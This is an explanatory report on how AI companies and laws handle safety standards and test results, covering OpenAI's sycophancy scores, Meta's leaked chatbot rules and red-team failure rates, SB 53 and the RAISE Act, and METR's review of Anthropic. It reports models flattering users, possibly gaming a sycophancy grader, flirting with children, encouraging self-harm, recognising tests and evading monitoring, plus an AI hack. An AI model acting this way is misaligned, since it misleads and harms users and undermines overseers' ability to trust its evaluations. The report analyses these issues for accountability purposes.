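OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives the clearest public measurement of sycophancy in its models. OpenAI scored replies to a fixed set of realistic conversations, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

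OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, so the fixed test may partly measure how well the model learned to score well with the grader. The results from real conversations make a genuine improvement more likely, but they are relative figures with no baseline. A 75 percent fall could mean a drop from 8 percent of replies to 2 percent, or from 0.8 percent to 0.2 percent. The card also doesn't give a sycophancy score that would have stopped the launch.

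Sycophancy results are harder to find in OpenAI's 2026 system cards. The August card for GPT-5.6 has no section on sycophancy, and neither does the safety section of May's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that its wider testing includes targeted assessments of sycophancy, so it probably still measures it without regularly publishing the scores.

The cards do report a related measure, emotional reliance. Simulated users hold long conversations with the model, and the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports an improvement over the previous model on this test. The test is a useful check on a serious harm, but it doesn't measure flattery, since a chatbot can praise a bad business idea like the soggy cereal cafe without making anyone depend on it.

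There is only partial evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise to stop launches over bad behaviour. Before OpenAI allowed wide internal use of GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent, the model had to pass new alignment evaluations, which test for problems such as getting around restrictions. These evaluations cover a different kind of behaviour from the personality problems of 2025.

The August 2026 update is a better test of the promise, because some scores on simulated conversations got worse:

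| Share of messages that complied with policy | Previous ChatGPT model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of messages that broke the self-harm policy rose from 3.3 to 9.9 percent, an increase OpenAI acknowledged was statistically significant. OpenAI still released the model. It noted in the model's card that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and that it would continue monitoring after launch.

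This resembles the decision of April 2025, since a reassuring live trial again outweighed a warning from another test. But this time OpenAI published the warning and used the trial to check for harmful replies instead of relying on users' approval. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult and ran without the product's additional safeguards. Still, the launch is hard to reconcile with a commitment to block releases on indirect measurements even when A/B tests look good.

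Small trials are also weak evidence about rare harms. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people at the time. A trial with 10,000 typical users would include about seven such users. OpenAI didn't give the size of the August trial alongside its reassurance, so readers can't judge how much harm the trial could have missed.

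## Meta's undisclosed chatbot rules and red-team results

OpenAI's rule against flattery was public, so outsiders could cite it when the company broke it. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, kept its chatbot rules and red-team results private. The public learned about the rules from a leak in August 2025, and about one set of results from testimony in a New Mexico court in February 2026.

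### The leaked content rules

On 14 August 2025, Horwitz's Reuters article *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's generative AI products. It covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Horwitz reports that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

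One section allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with users who describe themselves as children. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, it did not allow them to describe sexual actions to a child during role play. Other passages allowed chatbots to give false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children* points out that the "acceptable" replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Meta was describing the most it would tolerate, and may well have hoped for better. But a tester who has to pass or fail a reply needs to know exactly that limit, and anyone who tested a chatbot against this document would have had to pass one that flirted with a child.

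Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters sent questions in early August, the company removed the passages that permitted flirting and romantic role play with children. It also said the document did not comply with its broader policies. If so, the people who trained its chatbots were following rules that contradicted those policies.

Deleting a passage doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that Meta later changed the chatbots themselves so that they would not discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers.

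### How a shared standard spreads a fault

A company standard is supposed to stop a careless team from releasing a bad product. Meta's standard was itself faulty, so the teams that followed it most closely were the most likely to reproduce the fault.

A hypothetical example shows what a company gains and loses by using the same rules for all its products. If four product teams write their rules independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of including a particular bad rule, an average of 0.4 products will have it. The chance that at least one product has it is 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴), but the chance that all four do is only 1 in 10,000. If the company instead writes one standard for all four, with the same 10 percent chance of including the bad rule, the average is still 0.4 products, but the chance that all four have it rises to 10 percent.

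Sharing a standard makes faults occur together, though no more often on average. It also lets a single correction fix a fault everywhere, and a company can check one document much more thoroughly than four.

Several departments at Meta checked the document and approved it with the passage on children still in it. All the approvers Horwitz lists worked for Meta. Tan and colleagues wanted representatives of the people affected by a system to help choose its requirements, and a group of parents would probably not have approved the passage on children.

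Meta's history may also have played a part, since for years its content rules had mainly governed what users could post. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling content is different from producing it. A company can reasonably leave up a post that it would never write, so rules that define "acceptable" as whatever falls short of a violation make more sense for users' posts than for a chatbot's replies.

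The leak is a strong argument for publishing such documents. A reporter's questions achieved in less than two weeks what Meta's own approval process had not. Senator Edward Markey had warned Meta about minors and chatbots in 2023 only in general terms, but after the leak his *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* (Markey, 2025) could quote the rule. In *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, Willison finds Meta's decision to keep the document confidential understandable but frustrating, because documents like it are some of the best descriptions of how to expect these systems to behave.

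### What the red team measured

Two months before the leak, Meta had tested how its chatbots handled these subjects. A red-team report dated 6 June 2025 came up in the New Mexico trial, where the state was suing Meta over harm to children. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) gives failure rates for three groups of subjects. The table's two right-hand columns show calculations of what each rate could mean in ordinary use.

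| Subject | Failure rate in the tests | Failures per million conversations if 1 in 1,000 resembles the tests | The same, if 1 in 100,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% | 668 | 6.7 |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% | 636 | 6.4 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% | 548 | 5.5 |

This failure rate is an attack success rate, the share of the red team's attempts that drew a reply that broke Meta's content policies. Red teamers choose prompts to provoke such replies, so the rate doesn't mean that the chatbot broke the policies in two-thirds of all conversations, or even of conversations with children.

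The failure rate in ordinary use depends on two numbers that the red team did not measure, as well as the one it did. If h is the share of real conversations that resemble the tests, f is the measured failure rate in the tests and g is the failure rate in all other conversations, the overall rate is h × f + (1 − h) × g. The table sets g to zero, which is generous because a chatbot can also give a grieving teenager bad advice unprovoked. Even with g at zero, the overall rate varies a hundredfold with h.

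For teenagers, h may not be very small. In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Judge Bryan Biedscheid found it foreseeable that adolescents and others would use chatbots maliciously or mischievously. Meta "expressed exasperated surprise" that adolescents didn't use its chatbots as instructed, though it had spent much of the trial explaining how hard they work to get around its safety tools. A bored 14-year-old testing what a chatbot can be made to write is doing roughly what a red teamer does, so a failure rate above 50 percent is a fairly direct indication of the risk for that user.

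Sampling error is probably not the main problem with the figures. If 66.8 percent is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts, rounded to one decimal place, there must have been at least 184 attempts (with 123 failures). With 184 independent attempts, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. The other two rates could come from as few as 11 and 31 attempts, though a company of Meta's size presumably made many more.

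The rules the testers applied matter more. If they judged replies by the "Content Risk Standards" in force in June 2025, a romantic reply to a child could have counted as a pass. The 66.8 percent figure would then understate how often the chatbot did something that most parents would call a failure.

### Launched or not launched

According to Axios, Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and the state's expert witness on the report, testified that the results described the product as Meta had deployed it. Meta replied that these results were the reason it had not launched the product.

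By both accounts, the red team found serious failures before the public heard of them, but Meta and McCoy disagree about what the company did next. If Meta is right, the red team did its job and stopped a release, which makes this a valuable counterexample to the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, none of which did so. If McCoy is right, Meta knew how its chatbot responded to these prompts and left it available to teenagers.

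Neither side is impartial. Meta was defending itself against a claim for a large sum. NYU's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) notes that McCoy was a witness for the state and had already written about Instagram with Arturo Béjar, a former Meta executive who also testified. The court admitted McCoy as an expert in social media integrity systems. That experience is relevant, but it doesn't give an outsider special knowledge of which version Meta's testers were testing.

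Axios and NYU described the same testimony differently. Axios called the product "unreleased" in its headline. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* omits this qualification and states that the chatbots violated content policies "up to 67% of the time". Readers of the NYU page would probably conclude that the tests covered the live product, and might also mistake the percentage for the rate of violations in everyday use.

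Biedscheid's 68-page court order doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it never mentions the red-team report. Its only factual finding about chatbots, based on testimony from another expert, Brian Levine, is that the harm on Meta's platforms extends to users who interact with chatbots in a sexualized way. The record therefore doesn't establish either that the results described a live product or that Meta cancelled a launch because of them.

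Both accounts could also be partly true. Companies often build a new product on a model that already runs in an existing one, so tests of an unlaunched version might reveal a good deal about the version teenagers were using. Common Sense Media (2025), which reviews media for families, tested the live Meta AI product that summer, when it was available to users as young as 13. It found that the chatbots readily promoted suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug use. This shows that the live product had at least one kind of fault that the red team had looked for, but not that it failed as often as the version the red team tested.

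Meta could settle the question by disclosing which version the red team tested, which version was live on 6 June 2025, and who decided not to launch. A properly kept release review would contain all three facts.

### What the jury and the judge decided

The jury's verdict of 24 March 2026 was about Meta's social media platforms. The jurors found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law. Associated Press' *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (2026) reports that the accusations against Meta included hiding what it knew about the dangers of child sexual exploitation.

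The jurors' calculation of the penalty had little to do with chatbots. The judge told them to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platform because they weren't properly informed of the alleged risks, or who wouldn't have used it if they had been. They counted 75,000 and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, for a total of $375 million. The verdict was not a finding that Meta's chatbots failed two-thirds of the time.

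In May Judge Biedscheid heard a second phase without a jury, on whether the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone. On 6 August 2026 Biedscheid ruled that they were and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for treatment, screening and prevention, which brought the total to $942 million.

The order also requires Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using chatbots to simulate such interactions with a minor. This is nearly the opposite of the rule Meta deleted in August 2025.

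The chatbot order is a strict standard but hard to test. It sets no error rate, so on a literal reading one bad reply is a violation, and no company can currently promise that a language model will never produce one. Elsewhere Biedscheid did set a numerical target, requiring Meta to improve its rate of detecting new child sexual abuse material by at least 5 percent over five years, but it is unclear whether the 5 percent is relative or in percentage points.

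The order may also leave out the chatbots on WhatsApp, which Meta's content rules covered. Biedscheid found that WhatsApp did not contribute to the nuisance and excluded it from the measures, mainly because it doesn't recommend strangers or content to adolescents. That reasoning has little to do with chatbots.

Meta said it would appeal the order, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The measures are due to last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond to guarantee payment. The measures apply only to children in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline to introduce them, according to Huamani and Schuettler's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). While the order is in force, Meta must file a compliance report with the court every six months.

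New Mexico has since won a much larger sum from Meta. Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) concerns privacy and content moderation on Facebook, and appears to be separate from the case about children.

### When publication isn't enough

Meta's main defence before the jury was that it had told people about the risks. Its lawyer said in opening statements that Meta had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (2026). Meta also regularly publishes Community Standards Enforcement Reports, which estimate how much content on its platforms violates its rules.

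Biedscheid found these reports inadequate for two reasons. First, they were hard to find, because Meta's home page had no direct link to the section that holds them and app users had to go through several menus. Second, Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that the reports assess Meta's compliance based on the problems it can detect, rather than on how common the problems are. If Meta's software misses most of the messages in which an adult approaches a child, a report based on what the software catches will look reassuring.

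The judge called Meta's inadequate disclosures a significant contributing cause of the nuisance. As a remedy, Meta must show a banner with links to its safety and transparency pages at least once a month to adults in New Mexico and once a week to users under 18.

A company can publish extensive standards and results, as proposed, and still leave its users uninformed if it measures the wrong thing or puts the results where only researchers will look. A model card that listed excellent scores for spelling variation but omitted conversations with children would also leave users uninformed.

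### Tests of rival chatbots

Meta also had people test its competitors' chatbots. In 2026 WIRED revealed a project that the contractor Covalen managed under the internal name Cannes. According to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, hundreds of workers created accounts that gave ages under 18 on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI. They sent prompts and images designed to draw out replies the chatbots should refuse to give, then recorded the replies in spreadsheets. One round, which ended in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. The project was still running in April 2026.

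The prompts covered subjects including suicide, sex, drugs and eating disorders. Ticong (2026) reports in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* that Meta defended the project as an effort to benchmark safety. That is a reasonable purpose, because a failure rate of 55 percent is hard to interpret without knowing whether a competitor's chatbot fails on 5 percent of the same prompts or on 80 percent.

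The round shows that a large company can run tests on a scale few outside researchers could afford. If Meta divided the prompts evenly, each rival received about 15,000. By the rule of three, a chatbot that never failed in 15,000 independent attempts would probably have a failure rate below 0.02 percent on prompts of that kind.

But OpenAI, Google and Character.AI did not know about the tests, so they could not use the results to protect their own teenage users. If one of the chatbots regularly gave dangerous advice about an eating disorder, Meta may have known for months while the company that could fix it did not. Software companies have long had procedures for privately reporting security flaws to one another, as Aim Security did with EchoLeak, and dangerous replies to children are just as suitable for such reports.

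### The legal risk of frank records

A lawyer could conclude from the New Mexico case that it is safer for a company not to measure harm, because much of the evidence against Meta came from its own research. An internal test in June 2019 found that 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. A presentation in August 2022 reported that 18.3 percent of teenagers on Instagram showed signs of problematic use in a given week. A responsible company should make such measurements, but the First Judicial District Court cited both in its findings.

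This advice has some legal support. New Mexico's public nuisance statute applies only to someone who creates a nuisance "knowingly", and an internal test is good evidence of knowledge. However, the older common-law claim has no such requirement, and Biedscheid found Meta liable under both. If Meta had not known about the nuisance, the state would have lost its statutory claim but could still have obtained the order under common law.

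Whether testing is a legal risk also depends on how well a company can fix the faults it finds. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a chatbot has a serious fault. A lawsuit over the fault would cost $100 million, or $150 million if records show that the company knew about it. A test costs $2 million and a fix costs $10 million.

- Without a test, the expected cost is 0.2 × $100 million, or $20 million.
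- With a test and a complete repair, it is $2 million + 0.2 × $10 million, or $4 million.
- With a test and a repair that leaves 80 percent of the legal risk in place, it is $4 million + 0.2 × 0.8 × $150 million, or $28 million.

On these numbers, testing is worthwhile for a company if the repair removes at least about half of the risk. A company has little to fear from recording a flaw like the outdated video component that Microsoft's red team found, because the product team could replace it. It has more reason to fear recording failures in a chatbot's conversations with distressed teenagers, where a repair may help only a little. Companies would therefore be most afraid to keep frank records of the failures that most need study. A company can also choose not to launch, as Meta says it did in the case of the June 2025 report.

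There is little direct evidence that the fear has changed what companies do. Project Cannes continued for two months after McCoy's testimony, but spreadsheets about competitors' failures don't put a company in the same legal danger as records of its own.

Secrecy also creates legal risk. The jury penalized Meta because it hadn't properly informed users, and a company that tells parents plainly how its chatbot performed is less exposed to that complaint. Such a company can also explain its results before anyone else does. The public learned of Meta's 66.8 percent figure from an opposing witness, eight months after the test, with no agreement on which product it described.

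A company that publishes such a rate can still expect misleading headlines. It can limit the damage by also publishing the version it tested, the number of prompts and how it chose them, its launch decision, and the results of a retest after repairs. Microsoft's published case studies avoid the problem by leaving out failure rates, which is safer for the company but much less useful to a parent. Courts or legislators could reduce the risk further by giving some protection to records of tests whose findings a company promptly acted on. The protection should not cover findings the company ignored, because courts most need to see those.

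## Legal duties to publish, and METR's review of Anthropic

Meta could keep its chatbot rules to itself because no American law required it to publish them, and that is still true of most chatbot rules. But since January 2026 California has required the largest AI developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, and New York will do the same from January 2027. These laws make part of the 2021 proposal compulsory, since they require a company to publish a standard that it wrote itself. However, they don't cover errors such as misreading a dialect.

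### From voluntary frameworks to SB 53

The main document these laws require is a safety framework, a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own.

Microsoft's version, the Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, tracks three capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and advanced autonomy. Microsoft first tests its most capable models for early signs of these. If a model shows such signs, specialists examine it more closely and rate the risk from low to critical. Models rated high or critical need extra safeguards before release. The Responsible AI Standard is much broader, since it also covers products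 that could never contribute to a disaster.

A company that broke a voluntary framework risked little more than embarrassment, and it could change the framework whenever it liked. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a first attempt to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, announced a different approach in July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, based on the advice of experts Newsom had convened. Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, that September. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the act made California the first state with a law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

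The experts called their approach "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because companies have most of the technical expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. SB 53 is also meant to give legislators better evidence for the next law, since acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may mean acting too late.

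### What SB 53 requires

The Act's main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", defined as a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In SB 53, the California Legislature (2025) acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too, and that this may call for another law.

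A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

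The bill's central duty is to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, in the words of the California Legislature's summary. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to recognize dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks from using models inside the company. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

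When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report with the model's intended uses and restrictions, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, and the extent to which outsiders took part in those assessments. The developer must send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of the public, normally every three months.

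Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years, which lets an investigator compare it with the published version.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that honestly underestimates a risk hasn't necessarily broken the law. A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum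 penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

There appears to have been no public enforcement action in the law's first eleven months. That may mean companies complied, but the Attorney General also has few ways to learn of a breach. Usually only a company's employees know whether it ran a test that its framework requires, so the Act's whistleblower protections may matter more than the penalty.

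Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI's AI, and that Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, considers this a mistake. The law's narrow definition of a reportable "critical safety incident" covers injuries or deaths after the theft of a model or a loss of control over one, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. A model that breaks into another company's database without hurting anyone can fall outside this definition.

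### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, with amendments that bring it closer to California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the largest developers must implement, publish and adhere to a framework. They must also file disclosures with the state and report safety incidents.

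The most important difference from California is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the office can write detailed rules, which could, for example, specify how precise a threshold has to be. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In the European Union, the duties come from the AI Act. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show its compliance in another way. Only the code's safety and security chapter covers frameworks, and it applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

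| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| What the public receives | The framework, and a report on each new frontier model | The framework and other risk documents | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce a systemic risk |
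| What officials receive | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | Disclosure filings and incident reports | The full framework, full reports on models, and incident reports |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European approach gives officials more information than California's does, but less of it reaches the public. European regulators get the full report, so they can ask the company about a weak argument before anyone is hurt. If they overlook the weakness, or lack the staff to read closely, outside researchers have only a summary to work with. Californians get a longer document, but nobody in the state government has to approve it.

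The fines also differ enormously. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a European fine of up to €600 million.

### Why everyday reliability falls outside these laws

None of these laws would have helped the customers of the phone company in the earlier example. The company bought its language model from someone else, so it isn't a frontier developer. Even if it had trained the model, an insult, a leaked call record or a misread message would cause far less harm than 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

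OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update wouldn't have met California's definition either. The European code lists harmful manipulation among its systemic risks, but defines it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour on a large scale or in high-stakes decisions. It is doubtful that a chatbot praising bad business ideas would count. The AI Act's accuracy requirements cover high-risk uses such as hiring, but not an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

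Fisher Phillips, another law firm, points out that the RAISE Act focuses on catastrophe, while most state AI laws deal with subjects such as bias and discrimination. The focus is defensible, because requiring every chatbot developer to publish error rates would affect thousands of small companies. But it means that one company can have two standards with very different legal force. California could penalize Microsoft under SB 53 for a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, but would have to use another law if Microsoft overstated how well a product understands African American English.

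### When a published promise becomes a legal claim

That other law is usually consumer protection law. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive practices. Under a 1983 policy statement, the FTC considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about performance when it makes the claim.

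The FTC applied these rules to an NLP system in April 2025. Workado, a software company, had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text, and that the underlying model had been trained mainly on academic writing. The settlement bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. This is almost exactly what Tan and colleagues mean by a reliability failure, because the tool worked on one kind of language, customers used it on another, and the advertised accuracy didn't reflect the difference.

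How the law treats a company standard therefore depends on its wording. If the phone company published the following sentences, the results would probably be as follows:

| Published sentence | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| "We care about every customer." | Too vague to be true or false |
| "We aim to serve speakers of every dialect equally well." | A goal, misleading if the company has made no real attempt to reach it |
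| "We test every release in the five dialects our customers use most." | A factual claim, false if the company skips a test |
| "Accuracy in these dialects is within five points of the standard language." | A performance claim that needs test results behind it |

The last two sentences are the most useful to customers and the riskiest for the company. OpenAI's description of its Model Spec as a target reads more like the second. A goal can still create legal risk, because a court or regulator considers the overall impression. A company that advertised its standard next to the words "safe for your family" could have trouble arguing that the standard was only a goal.

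Federal penalties for a first deception are often weak. The FTC usually obtains an order to stop, and the company faces fines if it breaks that order. State law can be harsher, as the New Mexico verdict against Meta showed. But consumer law mostly applies to what a company has said, including statements made misleading by what it left out, so it rarely makes a silent company publish its error rates.

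### What an outsider can check in Anthropic's report

Some companies publish more than the law requires. In August 2026 Anthropic released a 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) on the dangers of misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend), AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that, as of 15 July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings was low, whereas in February it had rated the risk very low.

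The part on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving evidence. It also lists limitations. For example, Anthropic concedes that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. This structure helps outsiders see which claims the conclusion depends on and challenge the weakest.

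Outsiders can check whether the argument is consistent and whether the claims support the conclusion. Researchers can also run their own experiments on the Claude models that Anthropic sells. But the most capable model in the report was Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release, so nobody outside the company could repeat a test on it without permission. Outsiders also can't independently check how employees use the models or what the company's monitoring has missed. The "low" rating has no number attached, so it is hard to say what evidence would prove it wrong.

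Readers also have to rely on Anthropic for bad news. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in the report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out other admissions, including that Anthropic had directly trained on misaligned behaviour during a production training run. These admissions make the rest of the report more credible, because a company that only wanted to look good would probably not have volunteered them. However, an outsider can't tell how many similar facts Anthropic didn't find or chose to leave out.

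### What METR saw and concluded

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the misalignment part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

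METR's reviewers read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one. Those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so on this point the redactions made the public version more reassuring than the full one.

This matters because much of the argument for low risk depends on not having found anything. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10 percent chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and monitoring finds no sign of one. If the monitoring would catch such a fault 90 percent of the time, the chance falls to 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1 percent. If it would catch the fault only half the time, the chance falls to 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3 percent, which is almost five times as high.

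The same example (the numbers are invented) shows how METR could distrust the evidence and still agree with the rating. A catastrophe requires a model that both has the fault and can do enormous damage. If a faulty model had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be about 0.001 percent with the better monitoring and 0.005 percent with the worse. Most people would call both figures low. If the next model were more capable and had a 1 in 10 chance, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.5 percent. The quality of the monitoring would then matter a great deal, and a rating that relied on limited capabilities might no longer hold.

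Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the report, so they couldn't check its statements against Anthropic's internal records. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers know this only because METR disclosed the terms.

In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report arguing that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion because of later evidence, including METR's own evaluations. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and its summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a "no".

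The miscount probably made little difference. If 15 employees all answer "no", the true share of staff who would say "yes" could still be as high as 18 percent at 95 percent confidence, and a sixteenth "no" lowers this only to 17 percent. METR's complaints about the survey's small sample and its framing were more serious. Still, a reader who has only a company's summary could not catch a miscount like this.

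### Redaction and access

METR had much better access in its later work. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news article (Akinai 春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and it no longer has a veto over what METR publishes about risk.

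METR published its first results from a high-access assessment on 5 November. The terms and evidence had changed a good deal within a few months:

| METR's publication | Evidence it used | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, on the model Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and a few tests of its own | Could review and edit it before METR signed off |
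| October, on misalignment | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but removed nothing |
| November, on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, and did |

METR (2026) notes that the September evaluation came from an unpaid agreement, which removes one obvious reason to please the company. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

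The reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors, and anyone who worries about the pace of AI development should hesitate before demanding its publication. It is also convenient, because nearly everything important about a company's research could help a competitor. METR reduced the problem by insisting on the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where evidence is missing.

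METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low and that it was plausible the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic could disagree about the threshold even with access to the same private data, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

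That is a problem for a law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks. An Attorney General who wanted to prove that a company had ignored a threshold would first have to prove that its models had reached it, and would struggle even to form an opinion on that without the access METR had.

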